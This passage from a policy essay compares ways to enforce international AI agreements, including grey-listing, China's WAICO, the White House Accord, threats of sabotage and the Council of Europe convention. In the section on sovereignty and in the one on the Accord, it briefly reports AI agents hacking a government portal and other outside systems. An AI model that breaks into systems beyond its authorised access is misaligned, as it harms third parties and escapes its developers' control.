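| Conditional treaty | National AI Safety Institutes | Nothing specified; the developer must pause |

The last two designs could be combined so that a state that let a developer ignore a pause would lose its IAIO certificate. This would give the conditional treaty the penalty it lacks. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the IAIO's trade restrictions only as an incentive to join a treaty.

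### How far the comparison with finance holds

FATF has the least influence over governments that will accept isolation. Iran has failed to carry out most of its action plan since 2016, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a page from Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA. In 2026 Iran reported on its ratification of two UN conventions and on a framework for handling foreign requests to freeze assets, but FATF considers its reservations to the conventions too broad. North Korea's connections to the international financial system have increased despite FATF's call to cut them.

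The United States and China pose a different difficulty because their home markets are so large that their AI companies could survive losing many foreign customers. FATF has grey-listed G20 members, including Turkey and South Africa, but neither has nearly as much financial weight as the United States or China. Supporters can reply that access to foreign markets can matter to a country's companies even if it isn't vital to the country. The EU's AI Act already keeps non-compliant systems out of a large market, and an American developer that wanted to sell there would have a reason to press its own government for certification. That pressure would be strongest for commercial products and weakest for projects the government valued for its own security.

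AI also has no close equivalent of correspondent banking. A country needs to make payments every day, so it feels the loss of a foreign bank almost at once. But chips it has already bought and models it has already copied keep working after the seller cuts it off. Cloud computing is a closer match because a provider can switch off a customer's access immediately, and Scholefield and colleagues want cloud companies to adopt "know your customer" checks like those of banks. Even so, a state with its own data centres could keep running AI without the provider.

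Because five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, regulators would have few providers to supervise. But nearly all of those providers answer to the US government, so if they cut off a state's computing power, its leaders could plausibly describe an international standard as American export policy. Leaders of a grey-listed state cannot easily blame a single rival, because thousands of banks in dozens of countries avoid the state. A G20 coalition would help only if other governments had a real say in which states were listed.

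Grey-listing is also slow. Bulgaria spent three years on the list and the Democratic Republic of the Congo four. If the computing power of newly sold chips keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow sixteenfold in three years. FATF's timetable suits a government that needs to train prosecutors, but it would be far too slow for one hosting a dangerous training run. The pause in the conditional treaty is better suited to that emergency, while certification could deal with a state whose regulators fail repeatedly.

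### The burden on poorer states

Poorer countries have suffered much of the harm from FATF's system. In late 2024, more than half of the countries on the grey list were in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Basel Institute on Governance. These countries have less capacity to supervise banks, and most have small financial sectors that pose little danger to the rest of the world. When foreign banks pull out, people and businesses can lose access to financial services, and some turn to less regulated ways of moving money, which undermines the purpose of the listing.

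The institute disputes that the system is inherently unfair. Countries learn of their evaluations well in advance, and listing can bring them more aid for reform. Listing also does not always do visible damage. Standard & Poor's raised Croatia's credit rating while the country was on the grey list. But Croatia is a European Union member with ready access to finance, so its experience is weak evidence of how listing would affect a country such as South Sudan.

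FATF has accepted part of the criticism. FATF (2024) announced a reform that October which gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. It will normally not review the least developed countries, and any it does review may get two years to improve before being listed. FATF expects the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, quoted in *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), wanted FATF to go further and apply higher standards to the international financial centres that still facilitate illicit flows.

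The effect is hard to see so far. Of the 18 jurisdictions on the grey list after October 2026, only Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are wealthy. But the new criteria apply only to the latest round of evaluations, and several recent listings stem from earlier rounds. Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina, for example, joined the list in June 2026 based on reports from late 2024.

An AI regime could include this correction from the start by reviewing states in order of how much computing power they host. A country with no large data centre would have little to certify. For a country that wanted to build one but had no expert regulator, Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor companies on the government's behalf, which would cost less than creating a national agency. The country would still have to enforce the rules itself. If it failed to do so, members could refuse to sell it chips,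 and a state just starting to build an AI industry would have few other suppliers.

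## The case for capacity-building without penalties

A country with few places to buy chips has good reason to distrust a treaty that lets its suppliers cut it off. China and many developing countries object to enforcing AI treaties with sanctions at all. They see unequal access as the main injustice in AI, and sanctions as the way leading states keep their lead. They want agreements that help poorer states build AI and include no penalties.

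### An equal right to develop AI

The argument starts from China's claim to the United Nations that development is a fundamental human right in the digital era, and that a few developed countries must not dictate the world's AI rules. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports this claim in its summary of an analysis by the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, which sets out the Chinese case. The Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily also complained, in *Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026), that developing countries are seriously under-represented where governments discuss how to govern AI.

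An equal limit can preserve inequality between states that start from very unequal positions. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as MIRI proposes. American and Chinese companies could keep using the large models they had trained before the ban, while a Kenyan company could not train one. It might rent an existing model, but on the owner's terms.

Penalties would be unequal too. A sanction works when the state imposing it controls something the other state needs, and a handful of countries control the chips, the cloud services and the largest markets. The United States could deny chips to Zambia, which has nothing comparable to withhold in return. The Zhongjiao institute describes American export controls as a way to consolidate technological dominance. African countries are over-represented on FATF's grey list, which gives some support to the general worry about unequal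 penalties.

This is a better argument against lopsided penalties than against penalties as such. An equal right to develop AI need not cover every kind of AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets every party have a chemical industry but bans chemical weapons for all of them, and few people think this violates their equality. If superintelligence would endanger everyone, states could treat each other equally by forbidding it to all, starting with the United States and China. The harder question is whether the limits would also reach the ordinary technology a poor country needs. MIRI's draft is vulnerable on this point because its controls on outsiders extend to the chips in phones and laptops.

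China's own position complicates the argument. China has far less computing power than the United States but far more than any country in Africa. It is both a target of American chip controls and a seller of AI to the developing world, so it would gain twice from an order without penalties. China's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but a rule that protected Zambia's first large data centre from sanctions would also protect China's largest one.

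### What the General Assembly asked for

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building. Twenty-eight states, half of them African, sponsored the June draft. In the resolution, the Assembly declares that all member states should have equal opportunities to design, develop and use AI, and resolves to narrow the gap between countries.

The resolution is mostly a list of requests. The Assembly encouraged richer states to share knowledge, train people, give technical assistance and set up joint laboratories, and encouraged everyone to put more money into capacity-building. It asked governments to help extend access to infrastructure and skills, and the Secretary-General to report on the problems developing countries face. The resolution is non-binding, sets no funding amount or deadline for governments, and provides no way to check who has contributed.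 Under the resolution, technology should be transferred "on mutually agreed terms", so its owner can refuse.

Two passages in the resolution bear on sanctions, though neither uses the word. One calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and the other notes with concern that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter could hinder AI's development. A government facing export controls could cite both passages, and the government imposing the controls could reply that they are lawful. The resolution doesn't appoint anyone to settle such a dispute.

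The resolution also leaves out military AI. That probably made it easier to adopt, but chips in a university cluster can run military software too. A donor that gave chips under the resolution would have to negotiate its own checks on their use.

The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc that includes China, Russia and India, have taken a similar position. In the declaration reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, they proposed resources for one another's AI projects "on a voluntary basis" and cooperation that respects national sovereignty.

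### WAICO's founding agreement

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) puts this position into its founding treaty, which twenty-nine states signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened there the next day. Many of the governments represented had therefore chosen not to sign, at least for the time being.

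Eight more states joined within weeks. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union. Thirteen of the 28 states that sponsored the General Assembly draft, including Nigeria and Egypt, are also missing from the list, which suggests that a government can support the principle without wanting to join China's organisation. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, as Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *Foreign Ministry Welcomes More Countries to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

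Most of the states called members had only signed the agreement. China was the first to ratify it. Its legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so it then needed two more.

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes the agreement article by article (2026). WAICO will have two organs, a Council of all its members and a Secretariat. It will cover only civilian AI. It is supposed to build capacity, coordinate technical standards and governance rules, encourage open-source development, cooperate with the UN, and match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it. Any state may apply to join, and the Council decides on applications without fixed criteria.

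The Council can meet if two-thirds of the members attend. It tries to decide by consensus and, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 states ratified, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted. China has no veto under these rules, whereas both it and the United States would have one in MIRI's proposed council. Magliveras worries that WAICO might at first have only three members, so that one favourable vote could carry a decision. If two of the three attended, one vote would be enough only if the other member abstained.

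The only concrete duty Magliveras identifies for members is to pay annual dues. The Council will set these on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The scale has ten contribution classes and an additional class for the least developed countries. WAICO may also take money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council agrees and the gift does not distort WAICO's aims. A member can leave with a year's notice but still owes any unpaid dues.

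Magliveras describes no penalty for a state that develops AI dangerously. The account mentions no trade restrictions, loss of votes, suspension or expulsion, and no procedure for settling disputes between members. Chinese state media presented the lack of constraints as an attraction. CCTV News, in *The World AI Cooperation Organization Will Focus on Three Areas of Work* (2026), reported that joining would not place unnecessary limits on any country's AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves some room for limits later, but for now a member that trained a system its neighbours feared would not breach the agreement as Magliveras describes it.

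The Council may eventually be able to put pressure on a member that behaves badly, presumably by no longer offering that state training or joint projects. Magliveras also thinks WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty, though its members would still have to agree on what to do about a breach.

### Whose money and whose computers

According to CCTV News, WAICO's first priority is capacity-building through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, staff training and joint research. All of these cost little compared with computing power. The Zhongjiao institute says WAICO has a dedicated fund for training and for computing infrastructure in developing countries, but Magliveras does not list such a fund among WAICO's functions. The agreement leaves the budget to the Council.

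*China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI an "international public good". The phrase fits published model weights better than it fits computing hardware. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, a thousand universities can copy the file without leaving less for each other. But only one of them can use a given chip at a time, and somebody has to pay for the chip, the building and the electricity.

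UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI to help pay for capacity-building, with a target of $3 billion. At 2025 prices, the whole sum would buy about 96,000 H100 chips, with nothing left for buildings or staff. Those chips would equal about half a percent of the world's AI computing capacity, as estimated by Stanford HAI, so the fund would do little to close the gap with the leaders.

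It could still matter to a treaty that limits AI. If those chips were split equally among 50 countries, each would get about 1,900. A cluster of that size could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in roughly two weeks, and it is nearly twice the size at which Trager and colleagues want states to require licences for data centres. A serious capacity-building programme would create dozens of sites that a later treaty would have to monitor. Donors could make monitoring easier by registering the chips on delivery, which would cost little and penalise no one.

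The UN has also created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose terms the General Assembly settled in August 2025. Magliveras thinks these initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and writes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

WAICO's supporters answer the charge of rivalry by saying that the organization helps the UN. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), one of its functions is to bring global AI governance closer to the UN's own process, and Guterres attended the signing. But Magliveras reports a suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to steer UN discussions, and asks how a UN panel told to draft a legal text could avoid building on that work. Thirty-eight governments with an agreed position would be a large bloc in the Global Dialogue.

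### Dependence on Chinese technology

SESEC points out that most of WAICO's members have limited technology. It compares the organisation to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. This could happen without a treaty clause requiring it. If WAICO matches buyers with sellers, many of the sellers will be Chinese firms, because China has by far the largest AI industry of any member. A ministry whose staff have trained on a Chinese system will find it easier to buy the next one from the same supplier, and the country may base its standards on the systems the ministry already owns.

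On models, supporters have a fair answer to the worry about dependence on China. The Zhongjiao institute stresses that Chinese developers release the weights of models such as Qwen and DeepSeek worldwide without geopolitical conditions. A country that has downloaded one can keep running it even if it later quarrels with China. A poor country is also better off with two possible suppliers than with one, and CCTV News reported that membership does not affect a country's cooperation with others, so a government could use a Chinese model on an American cloud service.

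The answer is weaker for chips, maintenance and cloud services, which a supplier can withhold. A treaty without penalties does not protect its members from being penalised, because the United States can restrict chip exports without an AI treaty and China could stop servicing a data centre without one. A weak state might be safer under an agreement that spelled out when others could cut it off, who would decide and how it could regain access. Proponents of the equal-right argument tend to assume that a treaty's penalties would add to the pressure powerful states already exert. The penalties could replace some of that pressure if powerful states accepted limits on what they did alone. It is doubtful that they would, but developing countries could ask for such limits in return for joining.

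### No answer to a dangerous project

Critics could also object that WAICO would be no help in an emergency. Its purposes include addressing AI's risks collectively and promoting safe and trustworthy systems, but Magliveras's account mentions no compute threshold, audit or inspection that would turn those purposes into duties. If a member's laboratory began training a system that other members considered dangerous, they could raise the matter in the Council and ask for the training to stop. If the laboratory were military, the project would fall outside WAICO's remit.

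Open release makes it harder to threaten states with the withdrawal of help. Published model weights are the most useful AI resource a poor country can get for free, and nobody can take them back, just as nobody can take back skills. A fund could keep leverage over its recipients by lending them time on computers it controls, but giving them chips, models and training would make them more independent. WAICO's supporters speak mostly of independence, so the more their programme succeeds, the less anyone could threaten to withdraw. The record of earlier treaties can help show whether such threats make states comply.

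Safety duties would be pointless for most of WAICO's members. Lesotho and Togo, for example, are not about to build superintelligence, and a licensing agency would take scarce engineers away from more useful work. The same is true of nearly every other member except China, which founded the organisation. China has companies near the frontier of AI development, but WAICO requires no more of it than of Lesotho.

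Supporters can also argue for asking little of members at first and tightening the rules later. Light obligations bring in states that would stay out of a stricter body. Iran and Myanmar have both signed, and both are on FATF's black list, so neither looks likely to accept foreign inspectors. After taking part for some years, such governments will have officials who understand AI and a stake in the organisation, and the members could then add firmer rules. The ozone treaties developed in much the same order.

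The comparison makes WAICO look somewhat better than it is. Magliveras describes no plan or timetable for a protocol, and governments that joined on the promise of few constraints may vote against new ones. Even so, a government that had helped write a rule would find it harder to dismiss as American policy, although the United States, which has not joined, could dismiss it as Chinese policy.

The areas where the Zhongjiao institute thinks China and the United States could still cooperate include joint governance of extremely high-risk AI, such as models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and, as a separate item, capacity-building in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. Two agreements could follow that division. Under a broad agreement, states would share skills and computing power without penalties, while a narrow one would bind the few states able to build the most dangerous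 systems. Poor countries could then get help without accepting inspections. But the narrow agreement would need penalties that worked against the United States and China, and neither depends on the aid that the broad one would provide.

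## The case against a binding treaty

The Trump administration rejects a narrow binding agreement on frontier AI as firmly as a broad one. American officials expect AI to do far more good than harm and don't want governments to hinder it. Opponents of a treaty agree on little besides their opposition. Some legal scholars would accept treaties on particular uses of AI but doubt that a general AI treaty could work. Some of the people who fear AI most think a treaty would restrain only the developers who least need restraining.

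### Sovereignty and innovation

The administration took its case to the G20, a group of large economies, in September 2026. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration planned to ask members not to create any new institution to govern AI. Innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and issued a joint statement on 2 September. It called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, but left room for international discussions (G20, 2026).

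The ministers also adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), under which governments should apply existing rules and write new ones only to fill gaps. For example, a medical regulator would oversee an AI system that reads X-rays, and an aviation regulator would oversee one that helps fly a plane. Under the principles, governments should also consider what people lose when they adopt a technology late or never, and international cooperation would be voluntary.

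Opponents of a treaty can add that a global rule risks making every country commit the same mistake. If France restricts a kind of model and Japan permits it, both can see which fared better, and the one that chose badly can copy the other. A treaty would remove that comparison, and changing the rule would require the consent of governments that may prefer to keep it. The victims of an overcautious rule are also hard to identify, since a patient who dies because a drug was never discovered would not know that the treaty was the reason.

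Ministers agreed on the statement by consensus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), but this doesn't mean that every member opposes binding rules. China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, supported a leading role for the UN in setting standards at the meeting, the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported. Nine days later, a commentary on the Chinese portal China.com.cn (2026) claimed that the Carolina Principles disguise American self-interest. Britain, which published the G20 statement on its government website, has since proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. Because the G20 cannot compel anyone, members could sign language they only partly supported with little consequence.

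President Trump went further on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. He called AI "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News outlets report his next sentence differently. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes him opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust", as does the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), citing CBS News. Only the "globalist" version would leave room for strict American laws, but neither leaves much room for a treaty with penalties, because Trump also rejected "anything to control and stifle" the technology. At the same summit, President Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according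 to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

One reply to the argument from sovereignty is that AI already does harm across borders. Hürriyet Daily News notes that OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government portal, although Australians have no vote on the American laws that govern OpenAI. The G20 ministers affirmed that consumers would decide through free competition which models best meet their needs. But consumers judge a product by what it does for them, so competition may improve the models they buy without protecting anyone they use those models to attack.

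The United States also restricts what other countries do with AI. Days before Trump's speech, the Commerce Department issued a licensing rule for advanced American chips that covers data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, Business Standard reports. The rule is meant to stop China from using computing power abroad. Indonesia and Brazil belong to the G20, whose ministers had endorsed national sovereignty over technology about ten weeks earlier. Staying out of a treaty did not spare the two countries foreign limits on AI, and they had no vote on those limits.

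The argument about shared mistakes is harder to answer. It is persuasive for most uses of AI, where a country harmed by a bad rule can change it. But it fails for a mistake that no country could recover from, because nobody would survive to compare the results. Supporters of a ban believe that building superintelligence would be such a mistake, and the administration evidently does not.

### The White House Accord

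The administration's alternative is for companies to police themselves. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers more than superintelligence in the usual sense, and Trump ordered the federal government the same day to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord, which fits on one page, sets out four layers of checks on the companies. Two of these are evaluations by outsiders and independent supervision at board level.

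The accord's main advantage over a treaty is speed. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, three months after signing. The Council of Europe's AI convention was still not in force two years after it opened for signature. The accord also applies directly to the people who build frontier models, whereas a treaty reaches them only after governments have ratified it and passed their own laws.

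Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. A company that dismissed its auditors would break a promise but not a law. Of the five American companies that hold most of the world's AI computing power, only Google and Meta signed. No Chinese company did, so the accord does nothing to ease the fear that a foreign rival will race ahead.

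The case for self-policing also weakened on the day of the signing. According to Basu, The New York Times reported that day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outside auditors might have taken those warnings more seriously, but under a voluntary accord the company could still have ignored the auditors.

The accord might eventually make a treaty easier to negotiate. It mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the US government is considering giving it legal force. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". If American law required outside audits, inspectors under a treaty would have records to check and auditors to question.

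### Slow negotiations and a broad subject

Governments talked for 13 years before agreeing to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. They agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

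A treaty on AI in general might take even longer, since "AI" covers issues as different as homework and nuclear war. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), an article in a law journal at the University of California, Davis, compares AI with earlier technologies to work out which AI problems states could solve together. It recommends separate agreements on specific problems, because governments may agree more easily when they have less to bargain over.

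The kind of problem an agreement addresses also determines whether it needs penalties. States that want their AI systems to exchange data have to choose a common format, but once they have, none of them gains by using another. But with a limit on training, each state may do best if it cheats while the others comply. A single treaty covering both would bring inspections and sanctions into areas that don't need them, giving more governments a reason to refuse to join.

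This argument favours narrow treaties, which could include one on frontier AI. Only a few states can train the largest models, and limiting that training is a discrete problem. MIRI's draft has that narrow aim but uses much broader means, such as controls on research. A treaty that covered only the largest data centres would fit the article's advice better, though it would not cover smaller projects.

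The Geneva talks also weaken the case for the narrow approach. The article identifies autonomous weapons as a subject ripe for international rules, but after 13 years governments still have no draft. Such slow progress on one of the most promising subjects shows that narrowing the subject is not enough to secure a treaty.

Much of the delay comes from the Geneva conference's consensus rule, which lets a few opponents hold up everyone else. In the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban landmines left that forum because of the same problem and negotiated a treaty in little more than a year, but the United States, Russia and China did not join it. An AI treaty negotiated the same way could be just as quick, but it would probably leave out the two countries with most of the computing power.

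Governments negotiated the 1944 aviation convention quickly, even with the United States taking part, because they wanted planes to cross their borders and needed common rules. The leading AI powers do not yet have a comparable shared interest in limiting frontier development, so the objection about speed would probably hold if talks began today. It is a less reliable guide to how governments would behave after a serious accident, when they might want an agreement as much as they wanted air travel.

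### Sceptics who fear AI

Some people who believe AI could kill everyone still oppose a treaty, because they think powerful states ignore their promises whenever it suits them. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, and neither the United States nor Britain sent its army to defend Ukraine.

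These sceptics think AI makes breaking a promise even more tempting. During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders both expected a nuclear war to destroy their own country, even if they struck first. A leader who expects a superintelligence to be obedient may instead believe that the first country to build one can disarm all the others. That belief could be disastrously wrong, since a system that nobody controls would threaten its builder too, but leaders act on the odds as they see them. Scientists disagree about the danger, and they might not have the evidence to settle the question until a catastrophe happens.

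A treaty that states can break undetected could be worse than none. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned them. If a government did the same with AI, cautious companies in law-abiding countries would stop while its secret project carried on, and the first superintelligence would be more likely to belong to a dictatorship. Some sceptics consider a permanent tyranny run with AI worse than extinction.

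The Budapest Memorandum is weaker evidence against a binding treaty than it looks. Its signatories promised to consult one another if questions arose but set no penalty for a breach. It shows the danger of relying on a promise without enforcement, which supporters of a treaty with penalties also want to avoid. Other governments did respond to Russia's invasion of Ukraine with sanctions and large shipments of weapons, even though few thought their own survival was at stake.

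The scenario of a secret dictatorship project also assumes that only cautious actors would stop, but MIRI's draft treaty would bind both the United States and China. The treaty could still fail if inspectors missed a hidden project, so much of this dispute is about detection.

A reckless government can keep developing superintelligence whether or not a treaty exists. A treaty that stops cautious developers makes things worse only if they would otherwise have built superintelligence first and kept control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can keep control of a superintelligence built with today's methods, so in their view the world loses nothing when the most careful company drops out. Someone who gives that company a fair chance of success has much more reason to worry about a treaty that some states break.

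### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Fear of losing its AI project might restrain a determined government even if promises cannot. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could deter one another by threatening to disable dangerous AI projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Two months later, Barnett and Scher (2025) analysed a similar situation, which they called "Threat of Sabotage", in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI.

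Each government would watch its rivals' AI projects and interfere with any that seemed likely to give a rival a decisive military advantage, for example with a cyberattack on the data centre. A rival that expected this would have little reason to start such a project. If both sides expected it, both would hold back, perhaps without an attack or a treaty. Their leaders would not have to believe that AI could cause extinction, because fear of a rival's power would be enough.

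But the fear of falling behind is a poor guide to which projects are dangerous. Two governments with only that concern might tolerate each other's reckless projects as long as neither pulled ahead. Most countries also could not make credible threats themselves, and would have to hope that the great powers' threats protected them too.

The arrangement stays stable only if governments can see what their rivals are building and can sabotage it. Barnett and Scher think both are probably possible while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. They also say a project's security must keep its model from terrorists while still letting foreign governments watch its progress and sabotage it. A company that improved its defences against thieves might therefore alarm a rival government, which could attack while it was still able to.

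Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium in the scenario where states rely on threats of sabotage. They rate both risks as low for their preferred plan, an internationally coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgments, and they acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement. Threats of sabotage need much less cooperation, which is their main appeal to anyone who doubts that governments will sign a treaty.

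States that rely on unwritten threats of force would still need some cooperation, because MIRI's reason for writing down its own threat applies to unwritten ones too. A rival might object to a data centre of a certain size, a training run above some number of FLOP, or a model that can improve itself, and the government it threatens has to know which. If the two sides have different limits in mind, one may bomb a project that the other thought was permitted, or let pass a project that it meant to prevent. For the threat to work, they would have to agree on red lines, a way to check whether each side is respecting them, and what would end an attack.

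States could settle these terms through private messages between officials, which would avoid ratification and let each government publicly deny that it had accepted any limit. But private understandings are easier to misread, and a new president or party leader may not feel bound by them. Barnett and Scher leave open how states could move from mutual threats to a verified agreement, and suggest looking at benefit sharing and credible promises of non-aggression.

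## Whether principles can be made specific enough to break

A treaty with penalties needs red lines as precise as those needed for a threat of sabotage. Broad principles attract more signatures and last longer, but a breach of one is hard to prove. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, faced this trade-off when it wrote the first binding treaty on AI, and its negotiators mostly chose broad principles.

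### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

The convention sets out seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. For most of them, each party must "adopt or maintain" measures of its choice. The wording is often even weaker. A party must take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability, and must "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

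Some duties are concrete enough to break. Parties must give people a way to complain to an authority if an AI system violates their human rights, and must have a process for assessing and reducing AI's risks. The other parties could prove a breach if a country had no complaints procedure at all, but a country with a slow and unhelpful one could argue that it had complied. If a party considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights or democracy, it must only "assess the need" for a ban, so it can comply by considering a ban and deciding against it.

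For frontier development, the convention's exemptions matter more than its wording. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory could therefore train a model of any size, and the convention would usually not apply until the model was released.

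The convention covers private companies only loosely. A party must address the risks they create, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway chose the principles, the European Union will apply them through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that, according to the convention's official explanatory report, these measures can include voluntary ones. On that reading, something like the White House Accord might be enough to meet this obligation.

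Each party reports on its own performance to a conference of all the parties, within two years of joining and periodically after that. It also appoints its own supervisory body, which must be independent. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. The convention has no inspectors and no penalties for a breach. The conference can restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership for seriously violating the organisation's founding principles, or of an outside state on similar grounds. It cannot restrict a state's participation only for breaking the AI convention. Any party can leave on about three months' notice.

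Only the European Union has ratified the convention so far, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. If the remaining four came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force in April 2027.

### How the text lost its precision

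Earlier drafts contained obligations that would have been easier to break. Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that the first two, from 2022 and early 2023, gave individuals the right to human review, to see relevant records and to know when they were dealing with AI. Both drafts also applied to public and private actors. The July 2023 draft dropped most of this, and the final text contains none of these rights in that form.

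The negotiating records are closed, but *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, uses interviews to reconstruct the parties' positions. The United States would accept binding rules only on government use of AI, because Congress had not decided how to regulate companies. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the US position. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies unless a state opted out, but it had less need to insist because the AI Act would bind companies in Europe anyway.

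The two sides' roles were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, so that a government like China's could not join without accepting limits on its security services. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU member states had just insisted on exempting national security from the AI Act. The final convention included the exemption each side cared about most.

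Governments kept campaign groups out of the drafting sessions, but according to Hoxtell, the groups helped secure the duty to assess AI's impact on human rights and the statement that exempt security activities should still respect international law. They did not get companies covered by default. A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, regretted that the draft treated public and private actors unequally.

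Seeking broad participation has so far produced signatures more than commitments. The negotiators loosened the rules on companies largely to keep the United States involved. It signed in September 2024, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump. China, India and Russia took no part in the talks.

Stoyanova defends the convention by arguing that abstract duties need not be weak. Parties have to apply them consistently with human rights law, which courts make more specific with each case. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention has stayed relevant for decades partly because it isn't tied to particular technologies. Relying on courts works well when an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit, since that person can sue, but it works poorly for frontier training, where there may be no victim to bring a case until an accident has happened. The European Court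 of Human Rights also has no authority over the United States or China.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact has even broader principles. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants the G20 to agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
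- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors.

The second and third guardrails could become rules fairly easily. The same announcement promises a British cyber security law that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that skimp on security. An AI treaty could copy that deadline once its parties agreed on what counts as an incident. The fourth guardrail is much harder to convert, because a state can hardly be in breach of a treaty just because its citizens lack confidence.

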